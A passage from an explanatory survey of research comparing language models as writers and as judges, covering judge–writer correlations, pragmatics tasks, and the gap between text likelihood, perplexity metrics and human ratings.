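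The formula is derived for an idealized agent that assigns each answer a probability of being correct and never offers one it believes to be wrong. It also assumes that how common a phrase is affects right and wrong answers equally. Language models are not agents of this kind, as the researchers say, and post-training does not focus on requests for wrong answers, so the correction has to be tested in experiments.

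This time they trained the writer to follow the judge, on tasks where models judge better than they write, such as coding and following detailed instructions. The correlation was up to 27 points higher than with the strongest earlier method, and the corrected writing scores were up to 7.3 points better at separating right responses from wrong ones. The training also used some labels marking which responses were correct, so the improvement doesn't come from self-agreement alone.

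### Whether better judges are better writers

Liu, Liu and Cohan (2025), in *On Evaluating LLM Alignment by Evaluating LLMs as Judges*, asked whether models rank in the same order in both roles. They tested 15 models and used GPT-4o as the standard for writing and judging:

1. Each model responds to the instructions in a benchmark. AlpacaEval has 805 instructions, many of them open-ended, and Arena-Hard has 500 that are harder and more technical.
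2. GPT-4o compares each response with one from an older version of GPT-4, then compares them again in the opposite order. The model's win rate is its writing score.
3. Each model judges such pairs too, and its Cohen's kappa with GPT-4o is its judging score.
4. Spearman's rho compares the ranking by writing score with the ranking by judging score.

Rho was 0.839 on AlpacaEval and 0.971 on Arena-Hard. On WildBench, which has a more balanced mix of instructions, it was about 0.94.

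The judging test behind these figures excluded pairs in which GPT-4o's choice changed with the order of the responses. This removed 58.3% of the comparisons on AlpacaEval and 50.7% on Arena-Hard. A judge choosing at random would contradict itself on half of the pairs, so GPT-4o must often have been unsure or swayed by position. With the excluded pairs restored, rho was 0.743 and 0.793, respectively.

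Removing these pairs is reasonable, because other models shouldn't lose points for disagreeing with a verdict that depends on order. But it leaves mostly pairs with a clear winner, so the higher correlations are weak evidence of how well models judge close cases.

#### A perfect correlation with a large gap in every model

A high rho across models doesn't mean that any one model is equally good in both roles. Suppose one could measure on a single scale from 0 to 1 how closely three models match people in writing and in judging:

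| Model | Writing | Judging | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.20 | 0.60 | 0.40 |
| B | 0.30 | 0.70 | 0.40 |
| C | 0.40 | 0.80 | 0.40 |

The two rankings are identical, so rho is 1, even though every model judges far better than it writes. The results of Liu and colleagues are therefore compatible with the gaps in the summary study, but they can't measure such gaps, because a win rate against GPT-4 and a kappa with GPT-4o are on different scales.

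#### Comparing the rankings with people's votes

Liu and colleagues turned their finding into a benchmark, AlignEval, which ranks models by how well they judge 2,671 pairs of responses from Arena-Hard. GPT-4o supplies the correct verdicts in one version and Claude 3.7 Sonnet in the other. They compared AlignEval's rankings of 23 models with the style-adjusted ranking from Chatbot Arena, a website where people vote for the better of two responses.

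The table gives rho with the human ranking for several tests, alone and combined with IFEval. IFEval tests writing without a judge, using programs to check whether a response follows exact instructions.

| Test | Alone | With IFEval |
|---|---|---|
| Judging, with GPT-4o's verdicts as correct | 0.856 | 0.946 |
| Judging, with Claude's verdicts as correct | 0.885 | 0.946 |
| Judging, with human verdicts as correct | 0.813 | 0.904 |
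| Writing, graded by GPT-4o | 0.911 | 0.958 |
| IFEval | 0.919 | – |

How well a model judges text clearly helps predict how well people like its writing. But IFEval alone is a better predictor than any of the judging tests, and adding AlignEval to IFEval raises rho by only 0.027.

Much of the correlation also comes from the wide range of models, from 2 billion weights to 405 billion. Among the ten models that people rank highest, rho calculated from the published scores falls from 0.856 to 0.37 with GPT-4o's verdicts, and from 0.885 to 0.47 with Claude's. Any measure does worse on such a narrow range, and ten models is a small sample. The correlation for GPT-4o's direct grading of the writing also falls, from 0.911 to 0.55. Still, a judging score is better for separating strong models from weak ones than for ranking two strong ones. For example, Claude 3.5 Haiku ranks above Qwen 2.5 72B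 in people's votes, but Qwen scores higher in all three judging tests.

#### GPT-4o as the standard

A model that resembles GPT-4o will tend to write text GPT-4o prefers and, when judging, to make the same choices as GPT-4o. Its writing and judging scores would rise together even if neither reflected human judgement. Liu and colleagues observed some such favoritism. When they treated GPT-4o's verdicts as correct, an earlier version of GPT-4o ranked second of the 23 models, and when they used Claude's verdicts, Claude 3.5 Sonnet ranked first.

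*Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) offers one reason for this favoritism. A model judging answers marks a wrong one as correct if it would have made the same mistake. Judges therefore overrated models that were less accurate than themselves, especially those from the same company or family.

But resemblance can't explain the whole correlation. In the test with human verdicts, people set the standard for judging and other people's votes set the standard for writing, and rho was still 0.813. Liu and colleagues suggest that rho was lower than with AlignEval because the instructions in the human data were less carefully chosen. This test also used only pairs with a strong human preference, so it too mostly covers clear cases.

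The researchers warn that a developer could raise a model's AlignEval score by training it to judge, without meaningfully improving its writing. The link they found between judging and writing holds for models trained in the usual ways, but training aimed at one role could break it.

### Whether good answerers are good judges

Earlier studies disagree about whether models that answer questions well also judge answers well. *Do Before You Judge* (Lin, Wei and colleagues, 2025) reports that Tan and colleagues found a strong correlation, while Zeng and colleagues argued that the two abilities don't necessarily go together. Both groups compared models by their overall scores on a dataset. Lin and colleagues also looked at individual questions, using 11 judges and 21 tasks.

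Lin and colleagues compared overall scores and found that models that answered better usually judged better as well. They then asked whether a given model judges an answer more accurately when it can answer that question itself. Like the trivia judges, these judges called answers correct too often, by 11 to 22 percentage points on average, so a judge could be right about a correct answer without knowing the answer itself. To remove this effect, Lin and colleagues used a partial correlation, which measured how closely answering correctly and judging correctly were related while holding fixed whether the judged answer was correct.

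On three datasets chosen as representative, the partial correlation was below 0.3 in 25 of 33 cases and never reached 0.5. Both earlier findings can therefore be right. A more capable model tends to be better at both tasks, but knowing the answer to a particular question helps a model only a little in judging someone else's answer.

Among strong judges, too, agreement with people does not closely follow capability. Of the 54 models in *Judge's Verdict*, Llama 3 70B had the highest correlation with human graders, at 0.880, ahead of the newer GPT-4.5 at 0.874 and GPT-4.1 at 0.862. The differences are small, but they give no reason to expect the most capable model to agree most closely with human graders.

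Lin and colleagues strengthened the link by giving each judge its own answer as a reference. The partial correlation rose by about 0.35 on average and exceeded 0.5 in 22 of the 33 cases. This is roughly what the method should produce, since a judge that compares answers with its own will be right when its own is right and often wrong when it isn't. On MMLU-Pro, a set of multiple-choice questions, the method improved judging only for models that answered more than half of the questions correctly. For weaker models, it made the two roles agree more but the verdicts less accurate.

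### Closer to people or only to itself

Most of these experiments can't show whether greater consistency brings a model closer to human judgement. Li and colleagues, for example, measured gains in writing with answer keys on three tasks and GPT-4's grading on the other three.

One task in the RankAlign study does use human ratings. Annotators had rated how well one word could replace another in a sentence, and the study used the best-rated and worst-rated replacements as good and bad examples. It measured how often the judge scored a good replacement above a bad one. After training, this rose from 86% to 87% for Gemma-2-2B and from 82% to 90% for Llama-3.2-3B. Training the judge to match the writer therefore brought it closer to the human ratings, presumably because the writing probabilities contained information that was missing from the judge's verdicts.

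But the same two models got worse as writers. The researchers counted a replacement as accepted if its first token was among the model's 100 most likely next tokens. By this measure, the models' accuracy at separating good replacements from bad ones fell from 78% and 76% before training to about 52% for both afterward, which is close to chance. The judge also got slightly worse on the category questions, so following the writer doesn't reliably help even the judge.

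Whether consistency helps depends on which role changes. In the summary study, GPT-4o as a writer gave length far more weight than people did, but as a judge it gave length only slightly more. Training either role to follow the other would improve GPT-4o's consistency equally, but training the judge would move its verdicts away from people's, while training the writer would bring its summaries closer to what people prefer. On a task where the model writes better than it judges, training the judge would be the better choice. The consistency rate doesn't show which role is better, so developers need some human judgements of both before they train one to follow the other.

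## Pragmatics: recognising an apt reply compared with producing one

Testing a model as both a writer and a judge on the same material can show which role it performs more like people. Sieker and Zarrieß (2026) did this in *How Hypocritical Is Your LLM judge?* for pragmatics, which concerns what is appropriate to say in a situation, beyond grammar and literal meaning. They gave 14 models up to three tasks each, once as "speakers", who produce a reply or a missing word, and once as "listeners", who judge one. Many models scored higher as listeners, especially open-weight models, which anyone can download. A few of the strongest models scored higher as speakers.

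### Questions with a false assumption

"How old is the king of France?" assumes that France has a king. A good reply points out that it doesn't, while "65" accepts the false assumption. Lachenmaier, Sieker and Zarrieß (2025), in *Can LLMs Ground when they (Don't) Know*, wrote 882 questions of this kind in German, using the published positions of four German parties. One asks whether voters resented that the AfD, a far-right party, does not favor permanent border controls between EU states. The AfD does favor them, but Llama-3-8B replied that many voters seemed angry that it didn't. Human annotators labeled each reply as accepting the false assumption, rejecting it or unclear. They counted a reply as a rejection if the model said it didn't know enough.

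Sieker and Zarrieß reused these replies and others from a second German dataset called False Scenarios. A model's production score is the share of its replies that reject the assumption. To test judging, the model labels replies, and a label is correct if it matches the annotators' label. Only three models had replies with human labels, so this task excludes the other 11.

A random guess among three labels is right a third of the time. The last column of the table corrects for this, using the formula for judging trivia answers.

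| Dataset | Model | Producing | Judging | Judging, corrected for chance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| False Scenarios | Mistral-7B | 2% | 33% | 0% |
| False Scenarios | LLaMA-8B | 16% | 44% | 16% |
| False Scenarios | GPT-4o | 84% | 78% | 67% |
| False Claims | Mistral-7B | 10% | 38% | 7% |
| False Claims | LLaMA-8B | 21% | 43% | 15% |
| False Claims | GPT-4o | 38% | 63% | 45% |

Raw scores are higher for judging in five of the six rows. After the correction, only GPT-4o on False Claims still scores higher for judging. Mistral-7B's rise from 2% to 33% on False Scenarios is no more than guessing would give.

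Judges also had an easier job, because their prompt stated the false assumption. To reject the question about the AfD, a model has to know the party's position, notice that the question gets it wrong, and then contradict the user, which people often avoid out of politeness. The judge only has to check whether a reply accepted a statement already identified as false. Some of GPT-4o's remaining lead as a judge may therefore come from the knowledge its prompt supplied. Lachenmaier and colleagues also asked the models directly whether each party held each position. Including only the positions a model knew would make the comparison fairer.

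### Choosing "the" or "a"

"Please give me the apple" is a normal request if there is one apple on a desk, but it is odd if there are three. "A sun is shining" is odd for the opposite reason, since everyone knows there is only one sun. *Presuppositions of determiners are immediately used to disambiguate utterance meaning* (Schneider, Bade and colleagues, 2020) describes Maximize Presupposition, a principle linguists use to explain the second case. When two sentences otherwise say the same thing, a speaker should pick the one that takes more for granted, as long as what it takes for granted is known to be true. "The" takes for granted that there is exactly one, so the speaker should say "The sun is shining".

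Sieker and Zarrieß used short German stories about fruit in which the context calls for "the", "a" or "both". As speakers, the models chose one of two words to fill a gap. As listeners, they judged whether a finished sentence was appropriate. Random guessing would be right half the time in either role, which makes this the fairest comparison of the three.

| Model | Producing | Judging | Difference in points |
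|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen-3-14B | 42% | 98% | +56 |
| Mistral-7B | 60% | 96% | +36 |
| GPT-4o | 67% | 92% | +25 |
| GPT-4.1 | 97% | 99% | +2 |
| LLaMA-8B | 45% | 32% | −13 |
| GPT-5 | 100% | 86% | −14 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 100% | 82% | −18 |
| Olmo-2-7B | 49% | 20% | −29 |

Ten of the 14 models were better at judging than producing. Of the other four, GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 always chose the right word but misjudged some finished sentences, while LLaMA-8B and Olmo-2-7B did badly in both roles. Olmo-2-7B's 20% is so far below the 50% expected from guessing that the model may have mixed up the two labels.

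The models' advantage as judges comes mostly from stories that call for "the". In these stories, many models chose the word no better than chance, but as judges they nearly always recognised that "a" was wrong. In stories that call for "a", many of the same models almost always chose it, and some did worse as judges. The models seem to have a habit of writing "a". Sieker and Zarrieß suggest that they may be copying it from the story, which introduces the fruit with "a". GPT-4o showed a similar split with summaries, with a strong length bias when writing and a much weaker one when judging.

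Some of the differences also depend on how the researchers handled answers that their program couldn't read, for example because a model wrote an explanation instead of one word. Qwen-3-14B gave a readable answer for 66% of its word choices and 82% of its verdicts. Its judging score of 98% must leave out the unreadable verdicts, since it would otherwise be at most 82%. If its producing score counts unreadable choices as errors, Qwen was right on about 64% of the readable ones, and the gap between its judging and producing scores shrinks from 56 points to 34. Olmo-2-13B has the largest gap in favour of judging, at 71 points, but only 38% of its word choices were readable.

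### Simple deduction

The third task is closer to logic than to most of pragmatics. Sieker and Zarrieß include it because following a conversation also requires keeping track of what earlier statements imply. The problems come from Mondorf and Plank (2024), in *Comparing Inferential Strategies of Humans and Large Language Models in Deductive Reasoning*. One of them has three premises about marbles in a box:

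- There is either a white marble or a black one, but not both.
- There is either a black marble or a pink one, but not both.
- There is a pink marble if and only if there is a gray one.

The conclusion is that if the box holds a white marble, it also holds a gray one. This follows because white rules out black, a box without black must hold pink, and pink comes with gray. As listeners, the models answered "True" or "False". As speakers, they saw a conclusion with one color missing and had to supply a color that made it follow. Some gaps have several right answers. If "gray" were missing here, "pink" would also be correct.

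Six models scored higher as judges, six scored higher as producers, and two had equal scores. But random guessing would get 50% of the verdicts right, and 11 of the 14 judges scored between 36% and 56%. LLaMA-8B scored 51% as a judge, about what guessing would get, and 3% as a producer. About half of LLaMA-8B's color answers and all of Qwen-3-14B's were unreadable because the models didn't stick to one word, which accounts for much of the gap between their judging and producing scores.

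GPT-4.1 is the clearest case of the reverse. All its answers were readable, and it supplied a right color 69% of the time but gave the right verdict only 41% of the time, although a color is harder to guess. GPT-5 made no errors in either role. Claude Sonnet 4.5's scores, 32% for producing and 5% for judging, look like a large reversal too, but only 5% of its verdicts were readable. The published figures fit nine readable verdicts out of 180, all of them right. (The table of readable answers has the two roles the other way round for this task, but the text and the accuracies support this reading.)

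The models were told to give only an answer, without written reasoning. Mondorf and Plank had let five older models write out their reasoning, and even then a correct answer was weak evidence that a model had followed the argument. The smallest Llama 2 model was right in 46.7% of cases, but its reasoning was never sound.

### Whether a right judgement predicts a right reply

Two average scores can't show whether a model succeeds on the same items in both roles. Sieker and Zarrieß therefore compare the chance of producing correctly on items the model judged correctly with the chance on items it misjudged:

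Δ = P(right production | right judgement) − P(right production | wrong judgement)

Suppose a model judges 60 of 100 items correctly and produces a right answer for 45 of those, but for only 10 of the other 40. Then Δ is 75% − 25%, or 50 percentage points. If Δ is zero, the model is equally likely to produce a right answer whether or not it judged the item correctly.

For GPT-4o, Δ is 97.1% − 3.0% = 94.1 points on False Scenarios but 64.4% − 100% = −35.6 points on word choice. Sieker and Zarrieß conclude that judging and producing go together in only some tasks, and that recognizing a violation may interfere with choosing the right word. However, both Δ values could have arisen without any such link.

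In the false-assumption task, the same human label appears to decide both scores. A model succeeds as a speaker if annotators label its reply "rejected", and it judges that reply correctly if it also answers "rejected". A judge that gave this label to every reply would be right on all the successes and wrong on all the failures, so Δ would be 100 points even if it never read the replies. GPT-4o seems to have been close to this, since its published scores imply that it correctly labeled only about 10 to 15% of the replies that failed to reject the assumption. It would have scored 84% as a judge instead of 78% if it had answered "rejected" every time. LLaMA-8B's Δ of −16.4 points on the same dataset would fit a judge that leans toward "accepted".

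On word choice, a habit of writing "a" can produce a negative Δ. If 100 stories call for "the" and 100 call for "a", a model that always writes "a" produces the right word only in the second group. Suppose that, as a judge, it is right on all the "the" stories and 80 of the "a" stories. It has then produced the right word for 80 of the 180 stories it judged correctly (44%) and for all 20 that it misjudged (100%). Δ is −56 points, even though within each group the model writes "a" whether or not it judged the story correctly. GPT-4o misjudged only 8% of the stories, so its 100% also comes from a small number.

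The deduction results raise a similar doubt. Phi-4, an open Microsoft model, has a Δ of 94.9 points and Mistral-7B has a Δ of −54.8, yet both judged about as accurately as a coin toss. In the original problems, half of the conclusions follow. A judge that always says "False" is right on the other half, so its Δ depends only on which half has the gaps it can fill. Calculating Δ separately for each kind of item would remove both this problem and the one with "the" and "a".

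### Understanding before speaking in people

Sieker and Zarrieß point to a parallel in people. In a 2012 study of more than 100,000 young children in 16 developing countries, Bornstein and Hendricks found that comprehension typically comes before production and stays ahead of it. A listener can often rely on context, whereas a speaker has to choose and order the words while planning what comes next.

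The parallel with children is loose, because a child who understands "Bring me the cup" before being able to say it isn't judging whether a sentence is appropriate. The children were also still learning to talk, while even small language models write fluently. Sieker and Zarrieß do not claim that the same mechanism is at work in models. A better comparison would be with adults who both produce and interpret sentences in the same tasks. Schneider and colleagues designed an experiment of this kind for "the" and "a", in which participants first produced sentences and then interpreted them. They also describe an earlier eye-tracking study in which people heard a sentence and chose the matching picture. People inferred from "a" that there was more than one object less often than they inferred from "the" that there was only one. Model judges that do worse on stories calling for "a" may be making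 a similar mistake.

### Continuing a sentence and interpreting a pronoun

People also produce and interpret language differently in ways unrelated to accuracy. When people continue a story, they tend to write about John after "John infuriated Bill", since he caused the anger, and about Bill after "John praised Bill", since he presumably did something to earn the praise. If the next sentence already begins with "He", the verb still influences whom people take "He" to mean, but they choose John more often after both verbs than when they write the whole sentence themselves. Lam, Zeng and colleagues (2025), in *Leveraging Human Production-Interpretation Asymmetries to Test LLM Cognitive Plausibility*, tested whether models show the same shift.

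Psychologists explain the shift by how people use pronouns. Speakers often use "he" for the subject of the previous sentence and a name for anyone else, so a listener who hears "he" has a reason to think of John. Bayes' rule shows how this works:

P(John | "he") = P("he" | John) × P(John) / [P("he" | John) × P(John) + P("he" | Bill) × P(Bill)]

Suppose that after "John praised Bill", 30% of continuations are about John and 70% are about Bill, and that writers call John "he" 80% of the time and Bill 40% of the time. The chance that "he" means John is then 0.24 / (0.24 + 0.28) = 46%, up from 30% before the pronoun appeared.

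Lam and colleagues tested GPT-4o, Qwen2.5-32B and two Llama models on 541 sentences in four ways. They had the model continue the text, asked it to pick one of the two people, asked it a yes/no question about the first person, or recorded the probability it gave to "Yes" for that question. Only Llama 3.3 70B, when asked the plain yes/no question, shifted about as much as people did. The table gives the differences, in percentage points, in how often people or the model chose the first person.

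| | People | Llama 3.3 70B |
|---|---|---|
| Shift toward the first person with "He", verbs like "infuriate" | 16.8 | 20.8 |
| Shift toward the first person with "He", verbs like "praise" | 35.2 | 31.0 |
| Effect of the verb when continuing | 47.2 | 19.4 |
| Effect of the verb when interpreting "He" | 28.8 | 9.2 |

The model matched the shift, but the verb affected its responses much less. The researchers call the match an isolated case, and Qwen did not show the human pattern with any prompt.

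Even this match is weak evidence about how the models write, because the yes/no prompt has them answer a question in both conditions and never continue a text. In the "continuing" condition, the question also asks whom "the pronoun of the next sentence" will refer to, whereas people were given no pronoun. The models matched people worst when they had to write. GPT-4o even reversed the effect of the verb, continuing with the person named first more often after verbs like "praise".

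Older models had done well on a similar writing task. In *Do large language models resemble humans in language use?* (2023), ChatGPT completed sentences such as "Gary scared Anna because". Its completions referred to the second person named 95% of the time after verbs like "fear" and never after verbs like "scare". The word "because" probably helped, since a cause normally follows it. Lam and colleagues asked for a new sentence, which can just as well describe what happened next. In their example, Nick offends Steve and then decides to apologize.

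Sieker and Zarrieß used only one judging prompt per task, which matters because so much depends on the wording. In the pronoun study, GPT-4o showed the human shift when it answered yes or no. When the researchers used the probability of "Yes" instead, the shift disappeared for verbs like "infuriate" and reversed for verbs like "praise". GPT-5's 14-point reversal on word choice could also change with a different prompt.

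## The probability of a text compared with human judgement of it

Over much of the range, people rate texts higher the more likely a model is to write them, but ratings fall among the most likely texts. If writing and judging were one ability, people should rate those texts highest.

Researchers usually report likelihood as perplexity, the exponential of the loss per token:

perplexity = exp(−(1/n) × log p(x₁ … xₙ))

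The opening "They owe money" had a loss of 1.07 per token, which is a perplexity of 2.9. A lower perplexity means the text is more probable per token. A model that gave every token a probability of 1/10 would have a perplexity of 10, as if it were choosing among ten equally likely tokens each time.

### Probable text that people dislike

In *The Curious Case of Neural Text Degeneration*, Holtzman, Buys and colleagues (2019) had GPT-2 Large, an OpenAI model with 762 million weights, continue the openings of web documents. They generated 5,000 passages of up to 200 tokens with each of several methods. Greedy decoding always takes the most probable next token. Beam search extends several partial texts at once, here 16, and keeps the most probable ones. Pure sampling draws each token from the model's full distribution. The last column gives the share of passages that ended with the same phrase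 at least three times in a row.

| Text | Perplexity | Ends in a loop |
|---|---|---|
| Written by people | 12.38 | 0.28% |
| Greedy decoding | 1.50 | 73.66% |
| Beam search | 1.48 | 28.94% |
| Pure sampling | 22.73 | 0.22% |
| Nucleus sampling | 13.13 | 0.36% |

When asked to continue a story about English-speaking unicorns, GPT-2 with beam search kept repeating the name "Universidad Nacional Autónoma de México". Most phrases tested became more probable with each repetition, so a loop reinforces itself once it starts. *Neural Text Generation with Unlikelihood Training* (2019) reports a similar problem in another model, where 43% of word sequences in greedy continuations were repeats, compared with 0.5% in human text.

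A more thorough search would not help, because the text from beam search was already far more probable than human text. When beam search kept 64 or more partial texts, the text it found most probable under GPT-2 was usually one that ended immediately, which is the most extreme form of the bias toward short texts.

Holtzman and colleagues suggest that people avoid stating the obvious, so their writing keeps moving to less predictable, more informative words. They also doubt that larger models trained with the same loss would solve the problem.

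The most probable text can also be a bad one for a purely statistical reason. If a coin lands heads 60% of the time, the most probable sequence of 100 tosses is 100 heads, although a typical sequence has about 40 tails. Even a perfect model of human writing could therefore give its highest probability to a text no person would write. If a model ranks a bad text as most probable, that doesn't prove it learned human writing badly, though GPT-2's loops suggest that GPT-2 also overrates repetition.

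Pure sampling has the opposite problem. Tens of thousands of tokens each have a tiny probability, but together they come up often enough to make the text incoherent. Nucleus sampling, the method the researchers propose, draws only from the smallest set of tokens whose probabilities add up to a chosen total, 95% in the table. The text it produces has a perplexity close to that of human text.

#### Ratings that rise and then fall

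In *Trading Off Diversity and Quality in Natural Language Generation*, Zhang, Duckworth and colleagues (2020) chose 100 GPT-2 continuations with widely different likelihoods and had 146 crowd workers rate them on a five-point scale from "Terrible" to "High Quality". The average rating rose with log-likelihood up to −58.09 and then fell. For texts of 30 tokens, the length used in their main experiment, that turning point corresponds to an average probability of about 14% per token.

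In one of the paper's examples, the prompt is about the Atlanta Falcons, an American football team. A continuation with a log-likelihood of −74 reads like a sports report, while a more probable one, at −14, soon starts copying the prompt. In another example, the prompt is about a company's phone menu, and a continuation with a much lower log-likelihood, −229, is a string of garbled names.

Fewer than 0.5% of the texts that GPT-2 produces by pure sampling lie beyond the turning point, so the fall in ratings matters mainly for methods that favour high-probability text. Within the range of probabilities that sampling normally produces, people tend to prefer the more probable text, though this is partly because the least probable texts are nonsense. The exact turning point is uncertain because the curve is based on only 20 averages of five texts each.

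Likelihood was a poor target even below the turning point. Zhang and colleagues built a sampler that favored probable texts but discarded any above a likelihood cutoff, and it did worse than ordinary methods that choose one token at a time.

### Sentences that models accept and people reject

Likelihood can fail to match human judgement even in text without repetitive loops, so filtering out repetition, though easy, is not enough to make it reliable. Golan, Siegelman and colleagues (2022) found such failures in *Testing the limits of natural language models for predicting human language judgments*. They tested nine models, from a table of two-word frequencies to GPT-2. They asked people which sentence in each pair they would be more likely to encounter in speech or writing. This question is about probability, so it should suit the models better than a question about quality. The participants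 were 100 native English speakers in groups of ten, and everyone in a group saw the same pairs.

All the sentences had eight words. A program constructed each one by starting with a natural sentence and replacing its words one at a time. Each replacement had to lower the sentence's probability under one model while keeping its probability under a second model at least as high as the original's. The program turned "Luke has a ton of experience with winning" into "Diddy has a wealth of experience with grappling", which is slightly more probable than the original under GPT-2. With the models' roles reversed, it produced "Nothing has a world of excitement and joys".

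People then chose between the natural sentence and the altered one. The model had given the altered sentence at least as much probability as the natural one, so people should have picked it at least half the time if their judgement matched the model's probabilities. They picked it less than half the time for all nine models. On 68% of these pairs, at least nine of the ten people in a group agreed.

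When both sentences in a pair had been altered, a model's probabilities could differ extremely from human judgement. GPT-2 gave "Anybody can behead a rattles an an antelope" a log-probability of −40.45 and "You can reach his stories on an instant" −64.92. The first sentence is about 40 billion times as probable under GPT-2, yet all ten people chose the second.

These pairs show that such errors exist, but not how common they are, because the program searched for them. On randomly chosen pairs of natural sentences, the nine models predicted human choices about equally well, and even the two-word table did quite well. GPT-2 was the best model overall. On natural sentences chosen because the models disagreed about them, GPT-2 was not significantly worse at predicting a person's choices than the other people in the group were.

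Some of the disagreement may also come from what people know. GPT-2 gave "Where is Vernon Roche when you need him" a higher probability than "Rust is generally caused by salt and sand", while all ten people chose the sentence about rust. Vernon Roche is a video game character, so the first sentence may be less unusual on the internet than it seems to most readers.

### Nonsense with a good perplexity

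Perplexity on a fixed set of human texts is a sound test of a model, because the model can lower it only by predicting those texts better. Some researchers instead have a system write texts and measure their perplexity under another model, usually GPT-2 Large. This is generative perplexity, a common test for diffusion language models, which fill in many tokens at once and refine them over several passes. Franca and Tong (2026), in *Hacking Generative Perplexity*, show how the test can mislead by splitting it into two terms:

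L × log(generative perplexity) = H(G) + D(G‖R)

L is the number of tokens per text, G is the distribution of texts the system writes, and R is the scoring model's distribution. The entropy H(G) measures how varied the system's texts are, and D(G‖R) measures how far they depart from what the scoring model would write. A system can lower its perplexity by matching the scoring model better or by writing less varied texts. A system that always writes the single most probable text under the scoring model gets the best possible score, better than a perfect copy of the scoring model would get.

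To demonstrate this, the researchers wrote four programs that need no training. One, Periodic-400, lists the 400 most common tokens in order of frequency, beginning "the. to of and a in that", and then repeats the list. A text of 1,024 tokens contains the list about two and a half times, and the repeats are presumably easy for GPT-2 to predict.

The table compares this program with real web text and some trained systems. The other two columns are Elo ratings, which turn wins and losses in pairwise comparisons into a score, as in chess. One set comes from nine people who compared 300 pairs of 35-word excerpts, and the other from Nemotron, a large Nvidia model used as an LLM judge. The two scales differ, so only the order within each column matters.

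| Source of text | Generative perplexity | Rating by people | Rating by Nemotron |
|---|---|---|---|
| Real web text | 17.1 | 1555 | 2553 |
| CoBit-M | 19.3 | 1459 | 1691 |
| Periodic-400 | 19.6 | – | 679 |
| Plaid | 20.7 | 1594 | 2026 |
| ELF-M | 22.0 | 1628 | 1817 |
| SEDD | 110.0 | 1349 | 1477 |

Periodic-400 beats all but one of the trained systems on perplexity. On a corpus of news sentences, a version with 64 tokens scored 29.4, compared with 56.9 for real text. Periodic-400 also passes a common check for repetition, scoring higher than real text on how varied the tokens within a text are.

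Nemotron rated Periodic-400 last, so asking a model to judge the text exposed nonsense that likelihood had missed. Among the 12 trained systems, however, the two methods matched the human ranking about equally well. Franca and Tong report a Spearman's rho of 0.67 between Nemotron's ranking and the human one, and the published scores give 0.66 for the ranking by perplexity. Most of the disagreement between the perplexity and human rankings comes from CoBit-M, which has the lowest perplexity of the 12 but is ninth in the human ranking. Without it, rho for perplexity would be 0.89. These values are rough because each system had only a few dozen human comparisons, but they fit the earlier evidence that likelihood agrees fairly well with human judgement on ordinary text and fails when a program exploits it.

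### Asking a model or reading its probabilities

Hu and Levy also compared models' answers with the probabilities the models assign to whole sentences, using pairs such as "Every child has studied" and "Every child have studied". In the direct method, they computed the probability of each sentence and took the more probable one as the model's choice. The two sentences differ in one word and mean the same thing, so a difference in probability should mostly reflect grammar. In the other method, they showed the model both sentences, numbered 1 and 2, and asked which was better English, then asked again with the order reversed to cancel any preference for a position.

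The further a task and prompt were from predicting the next word, the less the models' answers correlated with their probabilities. Models did worse when they had to judge one sentence on its own. In English, comparing probabilities directly usually worked at least as well as asking the model, but in a small test in Mandarin Chinese, GPT-3.5 was right about 60% of the time by probability and 80% when asked. The researchers suggest that the model, which was tuned for English, may have needed the extra Chinese text in the question to score Chinese sentences well.

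*Language Models Fail to Introspect About Their Knowledge of Language* (Song, Mahowald and Hu, 2025) repeated the comparison with 21 open models of 1.5 to 405 billion weights and about 1,000 sentence pairs. Both methods were accurate, but Cohen's kappa between their answers was only about 0.25. If each method got 10 of 100 pairs wrong, a kappa of 0.25 would mean that only about three of those pairs were the same for both methods.

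Models with fewer than 70 billion weights were more accurate when scored by the probabilities they assigned, while larger models were more accurate when asked for a judgement. Hu and Levy may therefore have found an advantage for probabilities partly because they tested small models. *Auxiliary task demands mask the capabilities of smaller language models* (2024) had already argued that the added difficulty of handling a question can hide a small model's abilities.

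#### Whether a model's answers reflect its own probabilities

If a model used its own probabilities to answer such questions, its answers should predict those probabilities better than they predict another model's. But models with similar training have similar probabilities, so a fair test must compare models that are nearly identical. Song and colleagues compared versions of a model that differed only in the random numbers used to start training. For every pair of models, they correlated one model's answers with the other's probabilities. A model's answers predicted its own probabilities no better than they predicted those of a nearly identical model.

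This is evidence that models don't judge grammar by checking what they would write, but it isn't conclusive because it rests on failing to find an effect. *Prompts and probabilities in the linguistic assessment of language models* (2026) raises this objection and points to other work in which models recognized their own output. The paper suggests that, if the result is right, a model may use something like factual knowledge to judge grammar, like knowing a bread recipe, and separate, implicit knowledge to write.

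Later tests found that asking a model for a judgement and comparing its probabilities give different answers, but they did not consistently favor either method. *A suite of LMs comprehend puzzle statements as well as humans* (2025) reanalyzed a test in which models had answered yes or no. Llama-2-70B had given some wrong answers, but its probabilities favored the right answer on every item. *Evaluating Pragmatic Reasoning in Large Language Models* (2026), which tested implied meanings such as "some" implying "not all", found no consistent advantage for either method. It also found no stable ranking of the prompts by how closely their answers matched the probabilities.

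Post-training also affects the comparison. In *Log Probabilities Are a Reliable Estimate of Semantic Plausibility* (2024), models without post-training were asked whether sentences made sense, and often favored the same answer regardless of the sentence. Instruction-tuned models came closer to people's answers but still accepted implausible sentences too readily. Poor judgements from a model without post-training may therefore reflect its ability to answer questions more than its knowledge of language.

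### Poems scored under a request to write and a request to rate

The probability a model assigns to a text depends on what the model has been asked to do. In the poem experiment of Marklová and colleagues, token probabilities shifted by an average of 0.010 after a reworded request to write the poem and 0.034 after a request to rate it. A shift of 0.034 would take a token's probability from 0.500 to 0.534 or 0.466.

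When the researchers added more requests, including one from a parent whose child wanted to hear a poem, the shifts between two writing requests ranged from 0.010 to 0.024, and those between a writing and a rating request ranged from 0.028 to 0.040. The ranges don't overlap, but the shift between the least similar writing requests is close to the smallest shift between a writing and a rating request.

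On average, the shift for rating was about 1.8 times as large as the shift for rewording in Llama-3.1-8B, 2.09 times in EuroLLM-9B, 1.72 times in Gemma-2-9B, 1.53 times in Mistral-7B and 2.11 times in Qwen2.5-7B. The last three are instruction-tuned, so the effect also occurs in post-trained models.

#### How the shift fades

The request mattered most at the start of a poem. For the first set of prompts, the researchers fitted curves to the average shift at token x, from the 10th token to the 100th:

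rating request: 0.0427 × e^(−0.0083x) + 0.0016

reworded writing request: 0.0052 × e^(−0.0096x) + 0.0058

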